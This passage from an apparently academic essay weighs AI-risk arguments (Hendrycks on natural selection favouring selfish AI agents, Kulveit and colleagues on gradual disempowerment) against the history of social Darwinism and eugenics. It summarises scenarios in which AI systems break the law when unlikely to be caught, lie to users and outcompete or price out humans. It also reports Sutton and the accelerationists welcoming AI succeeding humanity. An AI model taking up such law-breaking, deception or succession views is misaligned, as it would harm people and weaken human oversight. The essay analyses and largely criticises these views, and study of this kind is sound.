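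Selection in this industry acts on differences between firms. The AI systems could all be identical and do exactly what their owners want. The example becomes Hendrycks's argument if all hundred firms use AI, half of the systems obey the law, the other half break it when they are unlikely to be caught, and customers and investors prefer whichever does better. The arithmetic is the same, but now the AI systems vary. Better policing would reverse the result in the second industry and make no difference in the first.

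If only ten of the hundred firms had put AI in charge at the start, growth alone would take about 47 years to bring them to half of the output. If a tenth of the remaining human-run output also switched to AI management each year, because the owners could see what was happening, AI-run firms would reach half in about five years. So if gradual disempowerment happens quickly, it will probably happen mostly through imitation, though owners would still imitate partly because of the threat of losing ground.

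Suppose that after ten years, when the AI-run firms have 61% of output, the government introduces a rule that removes their advantage. It might require a human manager to approve every large decision, or it might tax AI-run firms until they too grow at 5%. With no difference between the growth rates, selection stops. The firms still differ and compete for customers, but the AI-run firms' share stays at 61% while the rule lasts. If the government repeals the rule, their share will start rising again from there. Similarly, Lo and Zhao find that helpful behaviour which people establish by restricting AI systems tends to erode once the restrictions end.

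Stopping the process is easier than undoing it. If the government taxed the AI-run firms until they grew at 4% a year while the others grew at 5%, it would take about 49 years to return the AI-run firms to half of output, reversing a shift that had taken ten years.

The rule also has to cover enough of the market. Suppose the industry is split equally between two countries with the same mix of firms, and only one adopts the rule, from the start. After 20 years, AI-run firms across both countries still produce 64% of all output, not much less than the 72% they would have produced with no rule anywhere. Meanwhile, the share of the industry in the country with the rule falls from half to 36%. Its citizens may decide that the rule is worth this loss, or they may vote to repeal it.

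A government in that position can also apply the rule to everything sold in its territory, including imports, so that foreign firms must comply or give up the market. Only the countries whose customers the firms need would have to agree. Military competition is harder to control this way, because a country cannot stop an invading army by denying it access to a market. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global and economic coordination could defeat his argument by preventing competitive struggles and so thwarting natural selection, though he clearly does not expect it.

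Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that the firms will help to write the rules. Their AI-run firms would have more money for lobbying and advertising every year. Using the state to protect people from the economy also makes people more dependent on the state. If citizens live on payments from a government that collects its revenue from AI companies, they lose the influence over it that taxpayers have. Edith Penrose made much the same point against Alchian. This is a good reason to expect that rules will be harder to pass the longer people wait, but it does not show that rules are impossible, since governments have taxed, broken up and banned rich industries before.

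The prediction that AI-run institutions will win therefore holds only if nobody with enough authority changes the conditions of competition, or if those who could change them cannot agree. Whether they can agree depends on politics and cannot be calculated from growth rates.

### How the arguments meet the requirements for a selection explanation

Both arguments predict an outcome, so they cannot yet meet every requirement for a selection explanation. They can still include a description of the evidence needed to meet the rest.

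| Requirement | Selfish AI agents | Institutions that need people less |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that others could count | Poor, because "selfish" covers everything from deceit to taking jobs | Fair for firms, poor for cultures |
| Variants that last | Copies can be exact, but developers redesign systems within months | Firms and states keep their ways of working for years |
| A comparison that includes failures | Possible for products that developers withdraw | Possible for firms, but few states disappear |
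| A trait that causes the difference | Mostly imagined cases | Plausible, but needs measuring in each industry |
| Growth, copying or imposition | Mostly choices by developers and customers | Probably copying more than growth |
| Planning as a rival explanation | Strong while people control reproduction | Strong for each decision, weak for the overall result |

Hendrycks's argument is weakest in how it defines the variants under selection. A researcher could replace "selfish" with something countable, such as how often a system lies to its user in a standard test, and then see whether systems that lie more gain or lose users. The comparison would have to include systems that developers withdrew for bad behavior, because selection worked against them. It would also need to separate the effect of lying from that of ability, since a very capable system might gain users despite its lies.

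Another difficulty for his argument is how long variants last. He answers that generations matter more than years, and that AI systems could pass through many generations quickly. But if people choose which systems to copy, faster generations only mean that people get what they are selecting for sooner. Speed helps his argument a great deal once AI systems reproduce without people.

For firms, the best evidence would come from an experiment like the one on Indian textile plants. Researchers could randomly choose which of several hundred small companies got help handing over their purchasing or pricing to AI, then compare profits, growth and closures over some years. Without random choice, a study might only show that well-run companies are quicker to adopt AI. The result could also change as AI improves, so a single study would not settle much.

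When a manager puts AI in charge of purchasing to save money, her purpose explains her decision. But people in general could lose influence through such decisions without anyone intending it. Selection, or the threat of it, can explain why one manager's scruples make so little difference to that result, because a competitor takes her customers if she refuses to use AI.

Gradual disempowerment depends on the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Selection cannot establish this claim either, but historical cases help test it. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. This is only a partial test, because both states still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, but it suggests that people can keep a right for some time after the state has lost one of its reasons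 for granting it. The experience of oil states suggests that people who have never had such rights find it hard to get them from a government that does not need their money.

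## Whether the charge of social Darwinism applies to arguments about AI

Talcott Parsons's 1932 definition of social Darwinism takes in any use of variation and selection to explain society, so it takes in both Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues. But it also takes in Veblen, who had no wish to defend the market, and it cannot show whether the arguments about AI repeat what was wrong with Sumner's or Pearson's. Four narrower questions are more useful:

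- Does the writer infer that whatever survives is better, or ought to win?
- Does the writer treat the outcome as inevitable?
- Does the argument depend on inherited differences between people?
- Does the writer oppose interference with competition?

The same questions apply to some writers who also expect machines to replace people, but welcome it.

### Writers who welcome replacement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would eventually seek their own fortunes while people, "their aged parents, silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999) he suggested that robots in a completely free market would displace people, much as northern mammals displaced most of the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined North and South America. Companies run by robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until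 people could no longer afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same thing. In their worst case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford even necessities. The two accounts share a mechanism, but whether the result is desirable is a separate question.

Moravec wanted machines to succeed humanity because he thought of them as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form". This is a parent's reason, and it would hold even if the machines had no competitors. It fits awkwardly with his forecast that the machines would price people out of food, since few parents would welcome that from their children. He also did not oppose interference with competition. He thought governments could tax the robot companies and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

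Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). When announcing a talk for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for, but not fear, "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He defended the word "inevitable" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Hendrycks could accept nearly all of this argument. Sutton adds the judgement that people should regard AI as their offspring and be proud of it.

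Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, goes furthest. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, is by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord. It claims that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and says people should follow this "will of the universe". It expresses no particular loyalty to biological life and says that nobody can stop the acceleration.

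| Writer | Does survival show merit? | Is the outcome inevitable? | Inherited differences between people? | Should anyone restrain competition? | In their own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner | Yes, if people deserve what they earn | The law is, the outcome isn't | Hardly matter | No | The law "cannot be abrogated by man" |
| Pearson | Yes, between races | The struggle is, a British victory isn't | Essential | At home, but not between nations | "the struggle of race with race" |
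| Hendrycks | No | Likely, but avoidable | None | Yes | "extinguish competitive pressures" |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Avoidable, though nobody has a plan | None | Yes | "it is currently possible to intervene" |
| Moravec | Partly | Yes, in the long run | None | Yes, for a time | "silently fade away" |
| Sutton | Partly | Yes | None | No | "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI" |
| Effective accelerationists | Yes | Yes | None | No | "You might as well embrace it" |

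None of the AI writers in the table relies on a ranking of human groups. Hendrycks makes one claim about human heredity, that evolution reinforced racist and xenophobic tendencies by favouring our own kin. But he attributes these tendencies to people in general and thinks strong social norms can overcome them.

The two warnings also call for restraining competition, which is the opposite of Sumner's advice and similar to Huxley's view that society should combat the cosmic process. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate aviation, and to cooperate across borders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenues progressively. They are pessimistic about such limits and expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by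 evading it.

### Survival, progress and merit

Hendrycks accuses the people who welcome replacement of confusing evolution with progress and goodness. The charge best fits the accelerationists, who treat the direction they think the universe is heading in as a reason to help it along. They also dismiss the worry that intelligent machines without consciousness will take over, saying such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If that were true, selection would guarantee that the winners had something worth valuing. But nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system to compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a civilisation, which he called a Disneyland with no children, that keeps growing after competition has removed consciousness from it.

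The accelerationists' fatalism has the same flaw as Sumner's. Sumner said that nobody could repeal the law of the survival of the fittest, yet he warned that interference would produce the survival of the unfittest. Accelerationists likewise campaign against people who are trying to slow the acceleration while saying that nobody can stop it. If the outcome were certain, neither the warning nor the campaign would have much point.

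Other enthusiasts sound more like stage theorists than selectionists. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds consolation in a scheme that leads the universe "from lower complexity towards higher complexity". This is close to Spencer's law of 1857. Hendrycks also cites the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. This view doesn't depend on competition between variants, but it does require a reason to think that later steps are better than earlier ones. Greater complexity is a poor reason, because a tax code can become more complex without improving.

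Sutton's case is harder to classify. He asks why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. "Greater" could mean more intelligent or more deserving, and the machines' success may be some evidence of the first but is no evidence of the second. Spencer's description of some members of society as "superior" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone could still share Sutton's pride without inferring merit from survival, just as a teacher can be proud of a pupil who surpasses her, though she would also want to know what the pupil went on to do.

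Hendrycks also answers these writers on their own terms. He argues that even someone who cared only about filling the universe with intelligence would lose very little by waiting, at worst a few galaxies a year, whereas a careless start could ruin everything that came after. Unrestrained evolution might also be bad for the machines themselves. Arms races waste resources, and selfish individuals tend to exploit generous ones even where everyone would do better by cooperating, so the machines might end up permanently at war.

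### The charge of eugenics

The most prominent critics to bring up this history are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. They allege eugenics more than social Darwinism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to greatly enhanced or non-human minds, and the other three concern how to reason well, do good effectively and give weight to the distant future.

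Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 *First Monday* paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person at most tasks) comes from values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability. Gebru also has a practical reason to care about this, since her institute, according to Time, studies the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

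Critics' targets include people who warn about AI. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins, and has written that the visions of effective accelerationists and effective altruists are "more or less identical". Other critics target the industry as a whole. Ongweso (2023), in *Eugenics, Environmental Ruin, and Surveillance*, criticizes California's technology companies for what he calls their original sins.

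Some of the claimed historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is real. The biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to a University of Fribourg account of his career. But his grandfather, T. H. Huxley, rejected eugenics, so even members of the same family may not share opinions. Transhumanism became an organised movement only in the late 1980s.

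Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is better evidence for the charge, because it lists "dysgenic" pressures among those risks. He worried that clever people might have too few children to sustain an advanced society, much as Sidney Webb had in 1907. He then set the worry aside because genetic change would be too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. In the same paper he warned that evolution might erode humanity's core values, and Kulveit and colleagues cite this passage as a precursor of their own argument about gradual disempowerment. A critic could therefore trace their argument back to eugenics through Bostrom's paper. But their argument is about firms, states and culture, and it does not depend on his worry about clever people having too few children.

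Most replies to Gebru and Torres have come from people sympathetic to the movements the two describe. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym captures some assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that those who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

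Leonard and Bannister made a similar complaint about Hofstadter's readers, who put opponents of state power and advocates of racial conquest under one name. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about restraining competition as much as Huxley and Sumner did. The label may still be useful for a history of ideas, as long as nobody uses it to predict what a particular person believes. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the 2024 paper, says that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to them.

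According to Torres, Andreessen responded by describing himself for a while as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, though he may have meant it as a joke. By contrast, hardly anyone ever called himself a social Darwinist.

### Checking for the old errors

An argument's association with social Darwinism does not make it wrong. AI firms would compete in the same way even if everyone who worried about that competition had been a eugenicist. But people who inherit an argument can inherit its mistakes, so the history is a good reason to check for them. The two warnings pass this check on the main points, with some minor flaws.

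Kulveit and colleagues do not infer merit from survival. They quote a study of competition between states which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". When they discuss culture, however, they make a weaker inference, from survival to usefulness, by saying that harmful customs which last usually provide some compensating benefit. Elster would have asked for evidence that the benefit helps keep the customs going. If many harmful customs lasted for centuries because rulers enforced them, culture has depended less on human welfare than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and the safeguard that AI would remove is weaker.

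They also illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They use the example to describe a condition and do not explain how it came about. Governments took land by war and broken treaties, and sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. A reader who took this for one culture outcompeting another would be close to Pearson's mistake, and would be ignoring Fracchia and Lewontin's warning that models of cultural selection tend to leave out power.

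Hendrycks's remedies sound like selective breeding. He wants safety research to help "cull unsafe AI agents", and he advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades. Treating people this way would be eugenics of the worst kind, but for software it is quality control, unless the software can suffer. Hendrycks anticipates this exception and advises against building AI systems that can suffer.

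### Chiang on capitalism and machines

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different objection in an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI behaved like a technology start-up, which pursues one goal, grows as fast as it can, destroys its competitors and ignores the consequences. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism". He thought a superintelligent machine might just as well spend its time proving theorems that nobody else could understand.

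Marx remarked that Darwin recognised English society among the animals, and Chiang in effect says that executives see their own companies in intelligent machines. Both remarks are about the origin of an idea, which, as Engels saw, does not settle whether the idea is true. Chiang's remark does weaken Musk's story, which does not explain why an intelligent machine would want only strawberries. Boudry (2025) similarly complains in *The Selfish Machine* that people are tempted to "project our own Darwinian demons" onto AI.

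However, companies build AI systems and decide what to use them for, whereas English capitalism did not shape wild animals. If a company trains a machine to increase its market share and the machine then behaves like a ruthless company, the resemblance is not a projection. Chiang's comparison is therefore a poor objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who could use it as a premise. They cite a 2021 paper in which D. Leggett calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and points out that the law can oblige a corporation to harm human welfare if its shareholders would benefit. Chiang came close to their view in *The New Yorker* in 2023, when he wrote that the danger to fear was AI in the hands of corporations that pursue shareholder value at the expense of workers and the environment.

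### Whether the history affects how people receive these arguments

If the memory of social Darwinism made people reject arguments about AI and selection, critics would probably mention it. The published replies to Hendrycks and to Kulveit and colleagues are mostly about mechanism. Boudry calls Hendrycks's paper "long and fascinating" and says its scenario is clear and specific, but disputes whether selection by companies and customers produces selfishness. Cowen wanted a formal model. The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, one of the few replies to the disempowerment argument that resemble social science, describes itself as "mechanism-based". Gebru and Torres do raise eugenics, but their 2024 paper appeared nine months before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they were attacking a set of values rather than an explanation of why some firms outlast others.

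These critics are unrepresentative. Boudry has published on cultural evolution, and Cowen is an economist, so neither was likely to be shocked by talk of selection among firms. The reactions of sociologists and anthropologists would be a better test, because they have remembered the quarrel over social Darwinism the longest. Kulveit and colleagues listed both disciplines, along with economics, political science and institutional theory, among those needed to work on the problem. Very few sociologists or anthropologists seem to have responded so far.

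Their silence has several possible explanations besides the history. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out only in January 2025, and a version of it, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference that few anthropologists read. The argument also depends on a technological forecast that many social scientists doubt or feel unable to judge. Even people who follow AI closely had been slow to take it up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, said he had been trying to make a version of the argument for some time "with little success". On present evidence, it is conjecture that social Darwinism's reputation has hurt the argument.

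One small check is possible on the authors' side. If Kulveit and colleagues feared the label, they might have avoided the vocabulary of evolution. Leaving out the list of references, these are the counts for the full text of *Gradual Disempowerment*:

| Word or stem | Occurrences | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "Darwin" | 0 | |
| "selection" | 9 | All in the section on culture |
| "evolution", "evolutionary" | About 25 | Mostly in the section on culture |
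| "compet-", as in "competition" | 28 | Throughout, many in summaries of other people's work |
| "incentiv-", as in "incentives" | 38 | Throughout |

"Gradual Disempowerment" mostly discusses firms and states in terms of incentives and competition, but it also makes a selection argument about them. Its summary says of decision-makers under pressure to use AI: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This sentence describes selection without using the word. An incentive works only if a manager pursues the reward, whereas selection works even if she refuses, because her firm then shrinks.

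Fear of the label is still an unlikely reason for the choice of words. In the section on culture they write freely of variants, selection pressures and parasites, and they compare cultural change with natural selection among animals. Someone worried about accusations of social Darwinism would have been more careful there, since the accusation would do the most damage in a discussion of culture. The authors probably took their vocabulary from the fields they were drawing on, with "incentives" coming from economics and "selection" from the study of cultural evolution. Hendrycks put "Natural Selection" in his title. Evidence from one paper cannot rule out caution, though, and somebody could ask the authors.

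Researchers could test whether the history of social Darwinism makes readers doubt the disempowerment argument by adapting the experiment on Darwinian wording. They could give sociologists, anthropologists and machine-learning researchers a one-page summary of the argument, in one version about "natural selection" and another about "competitive pressure". If the sociologists and anthropologists found the "natural selection" version less convincing, while the machine-learning researchers rated the two alike, the history would be a plausible cause of the doubt. If all three groups doubted both versions equally, the cause would more likely lie in the argument itself, perhaps in its forecast that AI will be able to do nearly all human work.
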